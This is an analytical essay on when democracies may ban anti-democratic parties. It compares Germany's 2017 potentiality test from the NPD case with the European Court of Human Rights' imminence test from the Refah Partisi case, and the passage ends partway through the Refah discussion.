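# Acting too early or too late against threats to democracy: the potentiality and imminence tests

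## Why the timing of a party ban is a problem

The potentiality test and the imminence test are legal standards for deciding when a democracy may ban a political party that wants to abolish it. Germany's constitutional court adopted the potentiality test in 2017, when it declined to ban the far-right National Democratic Party (NPD) because nothing indicated that the party could succeed. The European Court of Human Rights set out the imminence test in 2003, when it upheld Turkey's ban on the Welfare Party (Refah Partisi) and asked whether the danger to democracy was near enough. Both courts were looking for the right moment to act, but there are reasons to doubt that one always exists.

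Such bans rest on the doctrine of militant democracy, which holds that a democracy may restrict the political rights of those who would use them to abolish it, before they succeed. Karl Loewenstein, a political scientist who left Germany when the Nazis came to power, coined the term in the 1930s. In *The Case for Banning Anti-Democratic Candidates*, the Princeton political theorist Jan-Werner Müller credits him with influencing West Germany's postwar constitution, and adds that Loewenstein himself warned of the risks. A democracy that defends itself by undemocratic means can end up destroying itself. Müller's example is Turkey, which he thinks has always banned parties far too readily.

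### What a ban does

A party ban usually means dissolution by court order. In *Mapping ‘Militant Democracy’*, Angela Bourne and Casal Bértoa distinguish it from the milder measures of refusing to register a new party and taking away an existing party's right to stand in elections without dissolving it. They call a ban "lapsed" when the state dissolves a party but then fails to stop a successor from taking over.

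In Germany only the Bundestag (the federal parliament), the Bundesrat (the chamber of the federal states) and the federal government can apply for a ban. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Proceedings for the prohibition of a political party*, two-thirds of the justices in the panel must agree. The court then dissolves the party and prohibits substitute organisations, and it may confiscate the party's assets.

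Under the Federal Elections Act, as published by the Federal Returning Officer, a ban also unseats every member of the Bundestag who belonged to the party at any time between the application and the judgment. Members therefore cannot keep their seats by leaving the party once the case has begun. Constituencies that lose their member this way hold a new election, in which the unseated member may not stand. Seats won through a party list stay empty.

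Those empty seats are the most serious consequence for voters. People who voted for the party's list have no representative from it for the rest of the term, and no other party inherits the seats. Parliament hardly changes if the party had 1% of the vote, but if it had 20%, one voter in five loses the representation they chose. When the court dissolved the neo-Nazi Socialist Reich Party, in the first German ban, no statute provided for any of this. The judges derived the loss of seats from the concept behind the constitutional article, according to the court's press release (Federal Constitutional Court, 1952).

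### The two legal texts

Article 21(2) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, defines which parties are unconstitutional. In the Federal Returning Officer's English version, *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (1949), they are those that "seek to undermine or abolish the free democratic basic order" or that put the survival of the state at risk. The evidence may come from "their aims or the behaviour of their adherents". The free democratic basic order covers only human dignity, democracy and the rule of law, so a party can want a very different economy or a much smaller state without opposing any of them.

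A party's behaviour counts alongside its aims because its programme can mislead. The judges of 1952 had in mind Hitler, who swore loyalty to the constitution. They argued that modern revolutionaries work through many small, seemingly legal acts whose purpose becomes visible only when the acts are viewed together. On this reasoning, a state that waits for open violence may act too late. But Article 21(2) does not mention a party's size or prospects. Its words "seek to" describe an intention, which a party with three hundred members can have.

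Unlike Article 21(2), which gives the German court a power to ban parties, Article 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights limits what states may do. Its first paragraph guarantees freedom of association, which covers political parties. Its second paragraph allows only restrictions that are "prescribed by law" and "necessary in a democratic society", and only for listed purposes such as national security, the prevention of crime or the protection of other people's rights. Article 11 does not require states to ban any party, and a state that bans one may have to defend the ban before the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

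Most of the argument at the European Court of Human Rights is about the word "necessary", which the judges take to require a "pressing social need", much more than a measure being useful or popular. The court's *Political parties and associations* (2022), a summary of its case law, says that only "convincing and compelling reasons" can justify restricting a party. For example, the United Communist Party of Turkey formed in June 1990, and Turkey's constitutional court dissolved it thirteen months later, partly because its name included the word "communist" and partly for encouraging separatism. The European court found a violation in 1998, because the name alone proved nothing and Turkey had no concrete evidence that the party had chosen a policy that really threatened the state.

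The Strasbourg judges leave national authorities some room for judgement, called the margin of appreciation, and its width depends on what the state has done. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 11 of the Convention* (2023), a state has a wide margin when it punishes demonstrators who deliberately block traffic and a narrow one when it objects to their message. For party bans the margin is "limited". A German ban would have to meet both the German and the Strasbourg requirements. The Federal Constitutional Court (2017) maintains that the two are fully compatible, although it applies no separate test of proportionality.

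### The dilemma

In early 2024, when the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) was polling at around 20%, Müller said that a ban "doesn't seem worth it" while an anti-democratic party is small and "doesn't seem possible" once it has grown large. Bourne and Casal Bértoa trace the second point to Otto Kirchheimer's *Political Justice* (1961) and some later writers, who expected democracies to ban mostly small parties, either because a large party has a stronger claim to legitimacy or because banning it could cause an upheaval.

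As a party grows, the case for banning it gets stronger, but the ban gets harder to carry out. In between, there may be a window for action when the threat is serious enough to justify a ban and still weak enough for the ban to work. A state that acts before this window takes premature action, against a group that would not have succeeded, and one that acts after it takes belated action. The two errors cause different harms to different people.

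There may also be no right time for a ban. Müller reports this starker version of the dilemma from other critics of militant democracy. When nearly everyone supports democracy, the parties can agree on a ban but do not need one. Once the country has polarised and a ban is needed, they cannot agree on it because every politician worries about being the next target. This argument seems too strong as a general law, since consensus can erode slowly and a party can be dangerous in one region while the rest of the country is still united, but it does describe a real tendency.

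A large party can still be banned, and growth can make a ban legally easier to obtain. Since 2017 the German court has required specific indications that the party could achieve its aims, and these are more likely to exist for a large party. The obstacles are political. Bourne, in Verfassungsblog's *Party Bans and Populism in Europe* (2024), points out that large populist parties or their supporters sometimes hold positions from which they can veto a ban, and that it is hard to present a party with many voters as an existential threat to the community those voters belong to. In Germany, a party could gain such a veto by controlling the only three bodies that can apply for a ban, all of which are run by politicians.

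### The Nazi vote, 1928 to 1932

The rise of the Nazi party (NSDAP) is the usual evidence that there may be little time to act. The vote shares and seats below come from the Bundestag's *Reichstagswahlergebnisse und Mandate in der Weimarer Republik*, which relies on the election data of Jürgen Falter and colleagues. Some other tables round the last share to 37.3%.

| Reichstag election | NSDAP share of the vote | NSDAP seats |
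|---|---|---|
| 20 May 1928 | 2.6% | 12 of 491 |
| 14 September 1930 | 18.3% | 107 of 577 |
| 31 July 1932 | 37.4% | 230 of 608 |

The first jump multiplied the Nazi Party's share of the vote by seven in less than 28 months, and the second made it the largest party in parliament. By then the Nazis and the Communists, who agreed on little except their hostility to the republic, together held 319 of the 608 seats, so no majority could form without one of them.

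In 1928, a court would have seen a Nazi party that was small and apparently in decline. The Bundestag's *Wahlen in der Weimarer Republik* describes the party at that point as still electorally insignificant. A joint list of the NSDAP and another far-right party had taken 6.5% in May 1924, and a National Socialist list had taken 3.0% that December. The Communists, at 10.6% in 1928, had four times the Nazi vote, so a judge who went by size and trend would probably have worried about the Communists. Then the Depression came, which no one could have predicted from party programmes, and the election of September 1930 took place in the middle of it. If Weimar had a window for action, it seems to have opened around that election and closed within two years.

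The weakness of this example is that people choose it because of how it ended. Many parties have won 2.6% of the vote and stayed there. The Weimar figures prove that a fringe party can grow faster than a legal system usually moves, but not how often this happens.

### How often European democracies ban parties

Party bans are more common than one might think. Bourne and Casal Bértoa surveyed 37 European democracies from 1945 to 2015 and found that 20 of them had banned at least one party, in 52 separate cases. The other 17, including Denmark, Poland and Portugal, had banned none. The total depends on how bans are counted. Turkey accounts for 16 of the cases, even though the survey only includes Turkish bans from 1983 onwards. If a banned party's successor was also banned, that counts as a separate case. The French cases are only a sample. The survey includes bans that the European Court of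 Human Rights later found to be violations, but leaves out failed applications, such as those against Germany's NPD.

Half of the cases (26) involved minor parties with at most one or two per cent of the vote. This partly fits the expectation that democracies ban small parties but not large ones, though another 14 cases involved parties big enough to influence elections or the formation of governments. The Welfare Party had won 22% of the vote. Belgium's Flemish Block had reached over 24% in Flemish parliamentary elections by 2004, when courts ruled that it had broken the law against racism. It dissolved itself and came back as Vlaams Belang, so it is a doubtful example of a ban that worked. The list also includes several former ruling parties, such as Italy's Fascists, but their regimes had already fallen, so the question of when to act no longer arose.

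Bourne borrows a distinction from the legal scholar Gur Bligh between two reasons for banning a party. The first is the lesson of Weimar, that a party should be stopped before it takes power. The second is legitimacy, which means denying racists or supporters of violence the respectability of being a recognised party, whether or not they could ever win. Bourne places the bans on the Czech Workers' Party and the Basque party Herri Batasuna in the second group. The timing dilemma arises from the Weimar rationale. It is absent, or at least much milder, when the aim is to deny legitimacy, because the ban doesn't depend on the party's chances of winning. The 26 minor cases should therefore not all be read as premature action.

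### Kelsen's objection

The question of when to ban a party assumes that a democracy may ban one at all. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen denied this, and *The Kelsenian Critique of Militant Democracy* (Baume and Ragazzoni 2026) traces his position from the Weimar years into the period after 1945. In 1932 he wrote that a democracy which asserts itself against the will of the majority "has stopped being a democracy". He told democrats that "one has to remain faithful to one's flag, even when the ship is sinking". Kelsen, whom the Nazis later persecuted as a Jew, recognised the danger and thought that democracy defends itself less than any other form of government.

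Kelsen's objection rests on his theory of democracy. He held that nobody has access to absolute political truth, so the state must give every opinion an equal chance, and only a majority can justify imposing an order on those who reject it. He expected open debate and compromise between majority and minority to moderate the extremes. He allowed the law to forbid the use of force, and so drew the line between opinions and acts. He conceded that it may be hard to say where spreading an idea ends and preparing a coup begins, but thought democracy had to accept that risk.

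Baume and Ragazzoni find most of Kelsen's case for tolerance vulnerable. The line between opinion and act is blurred, some minorities have no prospect of ever becoming a majority, and Kelsen never fully explains why a majority would restrain itself. His theory also has an internal problem. He insisted that a minority must have a full opportunity to become the majority, but a party that abolishes elections takes that opportunity away from everyone who comes later. Tolerating such a party until it does so sacrifices the principle that was supposed to require tolerance.

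A more practical version of his objection still has some force. Carlo Invernizzi Accetti and Ian Zuckerman, two of the few theorists who side with him today, argue that any decision about who counts as an enemy of democracy is partly arbitrary, and that those in power can use it against ordinary rivals. Other sceptics would leave anti-democrats to the normal political process. Müller answers that these sceptics idealise the process, because a candidate who incites hatred, or who will claim fraud whatever the result, changes the contest by taking part.

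In the main reply to Kelsen, Loewenstein wrote that a democracy "cannot be blamed if it learns from its ruthless enemy" and uses a little of that enemy's coercion "in time". He accepts that a ban is undemocratic but defends it as the smaller evil, so his defence depends on the timing. A ban on a party that was never going to win prevents no greater evil. But for decades Germany's constitutional court treated a party's chances as irrelevant.

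## Potentiality: the German ruling on the NPD in 2017

### The rule of the 1950s

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court banned two parties in the 1950s, and neither ban depended on whether the party could win. The Socialist Reich Party (SRP) was an easy case in 1952. As the legal scholars Gelijn Molier and Bastiaan Rijpkema explain in *Germany's New Militant Democracy Regime* (2018), it closely resembled the Nazi party in its structure, members and ideas.

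The Communist Party (KPD) was a harder case. The federal government applied to ban it in 1951. By the time the judges ruled, on 17 August 1956, its vote had collapsed and it held seats only in the state parliaments of Bremen and Lower Saxony. Many people wrote to the court, some with threats, asking it to drop the case. The presiding judge answered them before he announced the main grounds for the decision, in a statement that appears in English in German History in Documents and Images' *Federal Constitutional Court Verdict Banning the Communist Party of Germany (KPD)*. He said that the government alone decides whether to apply for a ban and that the court may not consider political expediency. The judges even allowed that the state might one day readmit a Communist party in preparation for German reunification, but they still confiscated the KPD's assets.

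The 1956 judgment contains the clearest version of the presumptive test, under which actively pursuing an anti-democratic aim was enough for a ban. The judges required neither violence nor a concrete danger. The court could ban a party whose political course was fundamentally and permanently set on fighting the free democratic basic order, even if the party seemed to have no prospect of succeeding in the foreseeable future. The presiding judge said that Marxism-Leninism itself was not the subject of the case. People could still discuss it, but a party could not turn such ideas into a programme for action.

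This rule does not require judges to predict anything. A court applying it in 1928 could have banned the Nazi party while it was still a fringe group. But the court could also have banned a sect that planned a dictatorship and had little more than a newsletter, because the rule does not require judges to consider whether democracy needs the protection.

### Two attempts to ban the NPD

The NPD was founded in 1964. In 1969 it narrowly missed the 5% threshold for entering the Bundestag, with 4.3% of the vote, and then won no seats in any state or federal parliament for 35 years. The federal government, the Bundestag and the Bundesrat all applied to ban it in 2001. In March 2003 the court stopped the case without deciding whether the party was unconstitutional, because state informants had been in the party's leadership. According to the court's reasoning, quoted by the civil-rights organisation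 Humanistische Union in *Parteiverbote in der Bundesrepublik Deutschland*, proceedings will usually fall short of what the rule of law demands if informants serve on a party's national or state executive just before and during the case.

The Bundesrat applied again in December 2013, this time alone, after the authorities had withdrawn their informants from the party's executive committees. Seven judges heard the case over three days in March 2016. On 17 January 2017 they unanimously rejected the application, in a judgment that replaced the rule of 1956.

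The NPD argued that Article 21(2) allows the state to ban only parties involved in violent subversion. The Bundesrat argued that it is enough if a party's statements are meant to be put into practice and can lead to action. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017) rejected both positions. A requirement of violence would defeat the purpose of acting early, and the Bundesrat's standard would cover every party, since they all make statements they hope to put into practice.

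### From "seek" to potentiality

The judges first look for the party's real aims, which they may find in its leaders' speeches, its training materials and its newspapers as well as in its programme. A party that attacks only one of the three protected principles (human dignity, democracy and the rule of law) cannot avoid a ban by professing loyalty to the other two, because the judges regard all three as dependent on each other.

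The NPD clearly wanted an authoritarian state built on an ethnic "people's community". A brochure from its executive committee stated that an African or an Asian could never become German, even with German papers. During the 2009 federal election campaign, its Berlin branch sent 22 politicians with immigrant backgrounds a mock official letter telling them to prepare for their "journey home". The judges concluded that the NPD denied the human dignity of everyone outside its ethnic community, including German citizens, and would exclude them from political life. They also found the party similar in nature to National Socialism, which counts as evidence of its aims but is not itself a ground for a ban.

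The judges then turn to the word "seek" (in German *darauf ausgehen*, roughly "to be out to do something"). They infer from it that the party must act systematically and continuously, in a way that amounts to "qualified preparation" for undermining or abolishing the free democratic basic order. The party's actions need not be illegal, but isolated outbursts by members of an otherwise loyal party do not count. The NPD met this requirement too. It had a "four-pillar strategy" of fighting for minds, for the street, for parliaments and for a united far right under its own leadership. In 2015 it held 192 events with more than twenty people at each, and 23,000 people attended in total. Under the 1956 rule, the court would have banned the party at this point.

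The judges kept the part of the old rule that says a ban does not require a concrete danger. In German law, a concrete danger means, roughly, that harm will probably follow before long unless the authorities step in. Article 21(2) is preventive, and the judges wanted to stop such dangers from arising at all. In a passage that Molier and Rijpkema reproduce, the judges warned that if the state had to wait for a concrete danger, the party might by then be too strong for anyone to enforce the ban. This problem of belated action explains why the judges did not simply require a serious threat.

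In 2017, the German Federal Constitutional Court added potentiality to the requirements for banning a party. There must be specific and weighty indications that the party's efforts against the free democratic basic order could succeed. The court had held in 1956 that even a party with no chance of success could be banned, a view it now expressly abandoned.

The court derived the potentiality requirement from the word "seek" in Article 21 of the Basic Law. The article guarantees the freedom of parties in its first paragraph and provides for bans in its second, so bans are the exception and the court must interpret the power narrowly. Bans exist to prevent harm to the constitutional order, and a party that is entirely unlikely to achieve its aims poses no such harm. A party therefore "seeks" to abolish the order, in the constitutional sense, only if it has enough influence for success to be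 conceivable and uses that influence.

This is a strained reading of the word "seek". People seek plenty of things that they have no chance of getting, and in 1956 the same court had read the same phrase the opposite way. The argument from purpose is much better, but it is really an argument about proportionality, which the judges said they could not apply because Article 21(2) gives them no choice of sanction. Once a party meets the conditions, they have to declare it unconstitutional and dissolve it. They could therefore build restraint only into the conditions, and "seek" left the most room for that.

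### How likely success must be

The threshold is low. A party's success must be "at least possible", or must not appear "entirely unlikely". The judges rejected the view that the state may act only once success has become probable, because the drafters of the Basic Law had seen the Nazis rise and wanted early intervention. Whether such a low threshold would also satisfy the European Court of Human Rights is a separate question.

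Thorsten Kingreen, a German constitutional lawyer whose objections Molier and Rijpkema report, thinks the judges brought back the requirement of a concrete danger that they claimed not to need. He argues that specific indications that a particular party will realise its aims amount to a concrete danger. He is partly right, since both standards require facts about one party and its behaviour. But a concrete danger requires facts showing that harm is likely, while potentiality requires solid evidence that it is possible. A party with solid support and perhaps a one-in-ten chance of ever governing would probably meet the potentiality test without being a concrete danger.

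Kingreen also objects to the judges' appeal to Weimar. More recent historians question whether the Nazis dismantled the republic by legal means, point out that the Nazis themselves misused party bans, and put more weight on the lack of a democratic spirit in the 1930s. If they are right, an early ban might not have saved the republic, and the historical argument for a low threshold is weaker than the judges assumed.

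To decide whether a party has potentiality, the court makes an overall assessment of:

- the condition of the party, including its membership and whether this is rising or falling, its organisation, its finances, and its ability to mobilise people and run campaigns
- its impact on society, as seen in election results, publications, alliances and networks of supporters
- its representation in public offices and elected bodies
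- its means, strategies and measures
- any other facts that bear on whether it could achieve its aims

The list is unweighted, so, as Molier and Rijpkema point out, it helps a court collect the relevant facts but not judge them. They ask how many seats would be decisive, and what a court should do about a party that has many seats but that every other party refuses to govern with. A party with hardly any seats but a strong effect on public debate is just as hard to assess. Molier and Rijpkema consider this uncertainty acceptable given the extra protection that parties now have.

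### Success "by other means"

A party can achieve its aims by winning elections, joining a coalition or changing enough people's minds. All of these require supporters, and a small party will usually have too few. But the judges also consider whether a party could succeed "by other means", which depend much less on how many supporters it has.

The main example is force. A party that uses violence or crime to pursue its aims will normally meet the "seeking" requirement. The judges reason that a violent party disregards the state's monopoly on force, which is part of the rule of law, and interferes with other people's right to take part in politics freely and equally. They also treat force as a weighty indication in itself that the party might succeed. This is doubtful as a general prediction, because a group may turn to violence precisely when it has no other prospects.

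A party can also meet the requirement without committing a crime, if it creates an "atmosphere of fear" that is likely to undermine free and equal participation in the long term, even if only in a limited area. This effect must be objectively likely, so it is not enough that people feel threatened.

The clause is easier to understand if a party can partly achieve its aim by succeeding locally. Suppose that people in one town stop running for the council or going to public meetings because they are afraid of a party's members. Equal participation, which is part of the free democratic basic order that Article 21(2) protects, has then ended in that town. The party has undermined the order there without winning anything nationally. On this reading, force and intimidation already achieve part of the party's aim, and the court need not treat them as evidence that the party will one day take over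 the country. Potentiality is also different from popularity, so the court could ban a party with half a per cent of the national vote because of what it does in a handful of towns.

### The evidence on the NPD

The judges examined the NPD's prospects on both routes. These are the main figures from the Federal Constitutional Court:

| Measure | Finding |
|---|---|
| Federal election, 2013 | 1.3% |
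| European election, 2014 | 1.0%, one seat |
| Most recent state elections, western Germany | 0.2% (Bremen) to 1.2% (Saarland) |
| Most recent state elections, eastern Germany | 1.9% (Saxony-Anhalt) to 4.9% (Saxony) |
| Municipal seats | some 350 of more than 200,000 |
| Best results in single municipalities, 2014 | up to 27.2% |
| Best results at district level, 2014 | no more than 7% |
| Members | fewer than 6,000, down from 28,000 in 1969 |
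| Violent offences involving members and adherents | 20 in more than ten years |

The 27.2% is less alarming than it looks because the Bundesrat had picked out the municipalities where the NPD did best. Most had no more than a few thousand inhabitants, and some had only a few hundred. The judges noted that even these high shares did not win the party a council seat. Nationwide, it held fewer than 0.2% of municipal seats, and even in the east, where it was strongest, it had no majority of its own on any council.

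The NPD was weak partly because no other party in the federal and state parliaments would form a coalition with it or even cooperate on single issues, and the judges counted this against its chances of achieving its aims. Such a boycott reduces an anti-democratic party's potentiality and so makes a ban less likely. This seems right to me as policy, because the boycott already limits the party's power, as a ban would otherwise have to. But it also means that a party's legal status can change when a rival decides to govern with it.

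Its street campaigns did not make up for this. The NPD could draw a crowd against asylum seekers as long as it stayed in the background. Attendance at one regional anti-Islam group's rallies fell from around 600 to 120 once people noticed that the NPD was in control. More than 1,500 people came to the first three marches against an asylum seekers' home in Schneeberg, but only about 250 came to the fourth, where the party was more prominent, and most of those belonged to the NPD and its circle. Holger Apfel, a former party chairman, told the court that the NPD had always seemed more important than it was, and that its representatives had staged provocations in parliament to look effective.

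The date of the assessment also mattered. When the Bundesrat applied for a ban in December 2013, the NPD still held seats in the state parliaments of Saxony and Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania. It lost its seats in Saxony in 2014 and in Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania in 2016, four months before the judgment. The party would probably have failed the potentiality test in 2013 too, since it had no coalition partners then either. But a party near the threshold could cross it in either direction during the proceedings.

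The NPD was nowhere near the threshold. The Federal Constitutional Court's press release on the ruling, *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017), reports the judges' conclusion that success by democratic means appears "entirely impossible". This made the case easy to decide, but it gives later courts little guidance on parties closer to the threshold.

### Intimidation and violence

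The evidence on "other means" was more disturbing. The Bundesrat claimed that the NPD had created "national liberated zones", places where the far right dominates everyday life, but withdrew the claim during the proceedings. That left Jamel, a tiny village where right-wing extremists had become the majority. The Federal Constitutional Court did not doubt the village's character but treated it as a special case that involved a few people and could not be repeated in a larger village or a town. The Bundesrat also named the towns of Anklam and Lübtheen, where the NPD had won 9.3% and 10.7% of the municipal vote, respectively, and two council seats in each. Local initiatives against the far right were active in both towns.

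The main obstacle to proving violence was attributing it to the party. In 2015 the authorities counted 1,031 offences against homes for asylum seekers, 177 of them violent. The NPD had helped to create the hostile climate in which these happened, but the judges did not consider that sufficient. To attribute others' crimes to a party, they required evidence that it had given material or organisational help, had personal links to the group responsible, or had members who took part. The police had never identified the perpetrators of several attacks that the Bundesrat cited.

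The Bundesrat also submitted 57 convictions of NPD officials from a 25-year period. Most were for propaganda offences and petty crime, and many had no political background. These exclusions left the judges with the 20 violent offences in the table, including an attack by members of the party's youth organisation on a trade union rally in Weimar on 1 May 2015. The judges regarded most of the others as scuffles on the edge of political events, and concluded that the NPD did not "(yet)" have a fundamental tendency to pursue its aims by violence.

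The judges were similarly strict about the atmosphere of fear. The mayor of Tröglitz resigned when an NPD district councillor planned to lead a demonstration past his house. They accepted that he may have felt threatened, but held that marching along an approved route does not in itself interfere with free political participation. They acknowledged that NPD members had sometimes given people good reason to be afraid, but said the police and criminal courts should deal with this.

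The ruling is more open to criticism here than in its treatment of the election results. A party can in principle meet the requirement by intimidating people in one small area, but the judges wanted proof that the intimidation was objectively effective, that it came from the party, and that it reflected a general tendency. A party whose speeches encourage violence by people it has no formal ties with will rarely meet all of these conditions, even if the local mayor is frightened. A looser rule, however, would allow the state to ban a party for crimes committed by people it did not control and perhaps had never heard of, and a government could use such a rule against an opposition party it disliked.

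### Does the test reward weakness?

One can object that the NPD escaped a ban only because it was unsuccessful. The judges found that it had anti-democratic aims and was working systematically towards them, and only potentiality was missing. They made the party bear its own legal costs for this reason, although it had won. If it had been better organised and more popular, but otherwise the same, it might have been dissolved.

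Apart from any unfairness, by letting weak parties continue, the court may have to face them later, when they are stronger. A ban would then deprive many more voters of representation, and the party would have more means of resisting it. A party that cannot be banned at 1% of the vote can use the intervening years to recruit members, train candidates and collect public money.

Part of the answer is that a ban under Article 21(2) is meant to prevent harm, not to punish. It therefore makes sense to spare the NPD if it is too incompetent to do harm, just as it makes sense not to quarantine someone who cannot infect anyone. The members of a weak party also remain subject to the criminal law. The worry about a later, harder case is more serious. The judges answer it by setting a low threshold, which lets the state act as soon as the party could succeed, without waiting until it is about to win.

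Molier and Rijpkema defend the ruling as a decision to stay out of the democratic process for as long as possible. They add that it may reflect the maturity of German democracy. West Germany in the 1950s had little democratic tradition apart from Weimar, so strict enforcement of the limits on political freedom was understandable, whereas a stable democracy can allow more freedom. This argument is persuasive as long as the stability lasts, but a court that relies on it should also be prepared to intervene earlier if democratic institutions start to weaken.

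Even a low threshold only helps if the court can act in time. The second NPD case took about 37 months from application to judgment, and the KPD case about five years. If a party grew as fast as the Nazis did between 1928 and 1930, and the Bundesrat applied for a ban on the day the party's success first became possible, the judgment might come after the party had entered government. Parties rarely grow so fast, and the court could presumably hurry, but the delay still shortens the time for action by years, and nobody may be worried yet when those years begin. So the objection about the later, harder case still applies in part, to potentiality combined with slow proceedings.

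### Two reasons for calculating risk

Molier and Rijpkema distinguish two reasons why a court might consider a party's strength before banning it. Under the "risk to democracy" rationale, which is the basis of the 2017 ruling, a ban is unnecessary as long as the party is unlikely to do serious damage. The "negative effects" rationale compares the benefits of removing the party with the harm the ban might cause. The party's supporters might become more radical, go underground or turn to violence.

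Both rationales count against waiting until a party is in government. By then the danger is great, and a ban may provoke serious resistance or be impossible to carry out. The jurist Jörn Ipsen, cited in the paper, adds that if a party already has seats in parliament, people will probably say that those seeking the ban are trying to get rid of an unwelcome competitor.

The two rationales can conflict over an earlier ban. Molier and Rijpkema imagine an anti-democratic party with 15 of 100 seats in parliament and no real prospect of joining a coalition. On the risk to democracy rationale, the state might wait, because the party cannot yet do much. On the negative effects rationale, it may already be too late, because the party has a large following that might actively resist a ban, and the state should have acted when the party was smaller.

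This conflict exposes a gap in the potentiality test. The judges consider how much harm a party could do, but not how much harm a ban would do or how that changes as the party grows. If the backlash grows with the number of supporters, a ban would provoke the least backlash while the party is small, when it lacks potentiality and the court must refuse the ban. This does not make the presumptive test better, because even a ban that provokes little backlash seriously interferes with people's rights, and that interference achieves nothing if the party was never going to succeed. How much weight to give the negative effects also depends on whether bans radicalise people, which Molier and Rijpkema expect but do not present as established.

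### Excluding a party from public money

Since the ruling, German lawyers have distinguished a party that is *verfassungswidrig* (unconstitutional), which the court can ban, from one that is *verfassungsfeindlich* (anti-constitutional), which opposes the free democratic basic order but lacks potentiality. Anti-constitutional parties such as the NPD kept all the privileges of a party. A town that rented its hall to other parties could not refuse it to the NPD, and the state went on subsidising the party although Germany's highest court had found that it was working against the constitution. In 2015 the NPD had received €1.3 million in state funding, about as much as its members and donors had given it the year before.

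The judges had pointed out that Article 21(2) allowed no sanction milder than a ban, and that only a constitutional amendment could change this. Parliament passed one within months. Since July 2017, Article 21(3) has excluded parties from state funding if they are "oriented towards" undermining or abolishing the free democratic basic order. The exclusion lasts six years, and the applicants can seek its renewal. It also ends the tax advantages for the party and its donors.

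The drafters chose the verb deliberately. To be banned, a party must "seek" (*darauf ausgehen*) to abolish the free democratic basic order, but to lose its funding it need only be "oriented towards" (*darauf ausgerichtet*) doing so. The Federal Constitutional Court's *The party Die Heimat (previously NPD) is excluded from state funding* (2024), the press release on the first ruling under the new article, confirms that potentiality is "irrelevant" to an exclusion from funding. The party must still take significant and planned action against that order, not merely hold anti-democratic views. The presumptive test of 1956 has therefore returned in substance, with a milder sanction.

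The Bundestag, the Bundesrat and the federal government jointly applied to exclude the NPD from state funding. The party renamed itself Die Heimat ("The Homeland") while the case was pending, and its representatives did not attend the hearing in July 2023. On 23 January 2024 the judges unanimously excluded it for six years. The party had shrunk further since 2017, to 3,199 members at the end of 2020 and 0.1% of the vote in the 2021 federal election, and it was trying to turn itself from an election party into a "patriotic NGO". These facts would have helped it in a ban case but made no difference in the funding case, because it still held regular meetings, ran for office, recruited on social media and kept up its links with other extremists.

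Before reaching that result, the judges had to decide whether the amendment itself was valid. Article 79(3) of the Basic Law, the "eternity clause", protects certain principles, including democracy, from any amendment. Parties normally have a right to equal opportunities, and withholding money from one of them breaches that right. But the judges held that the protected core of democracy guarantees equal opportunities only to parties that respect fundamental democratic principles. They also found no violation of voters' dignity or their right to democratic self-determination.

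Ipsen and Kingreen had warned that exclusion from state funding could work as a "de facto party ban" and undo the protection that potentiality was supposed to provide. This is a real danger for a party that depends heavily on state money, as the NPD once did. But exclusion is less severe than a ban, because the party can still run in elections, keep the seats it wins and collect donations, so its voters do not lose their representatives. Excluding a party too early therefore does less damage than banning it too early, and the exclusion expires after six years unless the court renews it.

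The timing of the ruling was nevertheless odd, because Die Heimat had already lost its state funding in 2021 by winning too few votes. To qualify, a party must win at least 0.5% in a federal or European election or 1% in a state election. According to DW's *Top German court strips financing of extreme-right party* (2024), the case was partly symbolic, although the party could still lose tax relief. The sanction would cost a larger party far more, which is why the BBC's *German court ban on state funding for Heimat seen as model* (2024) linked the ruling to the AfD.

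## Imminence: the European Court of Human Rights on Refah Partisi

The German court let the NPD continue because the party was weak. Turkey's Welfare Party (Refah Partisi, or Refah) was leading the national government when a prosecutor applied to dissolve it in 1997. Turkey's Constitutional Court dissolved the party in January 1998. On 31 July 2001, a Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found, by four votes to three, that the ban did not violate Article 11. A Grand Chamber of seventeen judges unanimously reached the same result on 13 February 2003, in the judgment that contains the imminence test.

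### A governing party in court

Refah was founded in 1983, but its chairman, Necmettin Erbakan, had led Islamist parties since 1970. In a critical article on the ruling, *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey*, Christian Moe (2003) describes Erbakan's movement as immoderate in its speeches but pragmatic about office. It defended religious tradition and small provincial businesses, and it had governed with parties of the centre-left and the centre-right. Refah became the largest party in parliament after the general election of December 1995. In June 1996 it formed a coalition with the centre-right True Path Party, and Erbakan became prime minister.

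On 21 May 1997 the chief prosecutor at Turkey's highest appeal court applied to have Refah dissolved as a "centre" of activities against secularism, which the Turkish constitution protects. The following month Erbakan's government lost its majority and left office peacefully, according to Moe apparently because of pressure from the army, which had already staged three coups. Refah had been in opposition for about seven months when the Constitutional Court dissolved it on 16 January 1998. The case had taken less than eight months, a fraction of the time the German court needed for the NPD.

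The state took the party's assets and barred six of its politicians, including Erbakan, from party politics for five years. Five of Refah's 157 members of parliament lost their seats. Under the German rules all 157 would have lost them, so the Turkish ban was milder for Refah's voters than a German one would have been.

Under Turkish law, a party could count as a "centre" of anti-secular activities only if its members had been convicted of them, and Turkey had repealed the relevant offence in 1991. The Constitutional Court removed this obstacle by striking down the conviction requirement on 9 January 1998, and it dissolved Refah a week later. Moe thinks this looks like changing the law mid-case and applying it retroactively. The Grand Chamber said that Refah's leaders were experienced politicians, two of them lawyers, who could have foreseen the change. This argument is weak because it requires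 people to foresee that a court will remove the rule that protects them.

### The three questions

In paragraph 104 of the European Court of Human Rights' *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey* (2003), the Grand Chamber breaks the requirement of a pressing social need down into three questions:

1. Is there plausible evidence that the risk to democracy, if it exists at all, is sufficiently imminent?
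2. Can the acts and speeches of the party's leaders and members be attributed to the party as a whole?
3. Do those acts and speeches together give a clear picture of a society that the party wants and that is incompatible with democracy?

The judges also consider the country's history and whether the penalty is proportionate. The first question, how near the danger is, depends on the answers to the other two, because it arises only if the party has undemocratic aims.

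Attribution was difficult because neither Refah's constitution nor its coalition programme contained anything undemocratic, so the case rested on what seven of its politicians had said and done. The judges attributed the words of the chairman and the two vice-chairmen to the party almost automatically. They also attributed to it the words of three members of parliament and a mayor, because Refah had put these people forward for important posts and had used a recording of one of the speeches to train its members. Refah expelled the three members of parliament, but only after the prosecutor had started the case, and the judges saw the expulsions as an attempt to avoid dissolution.

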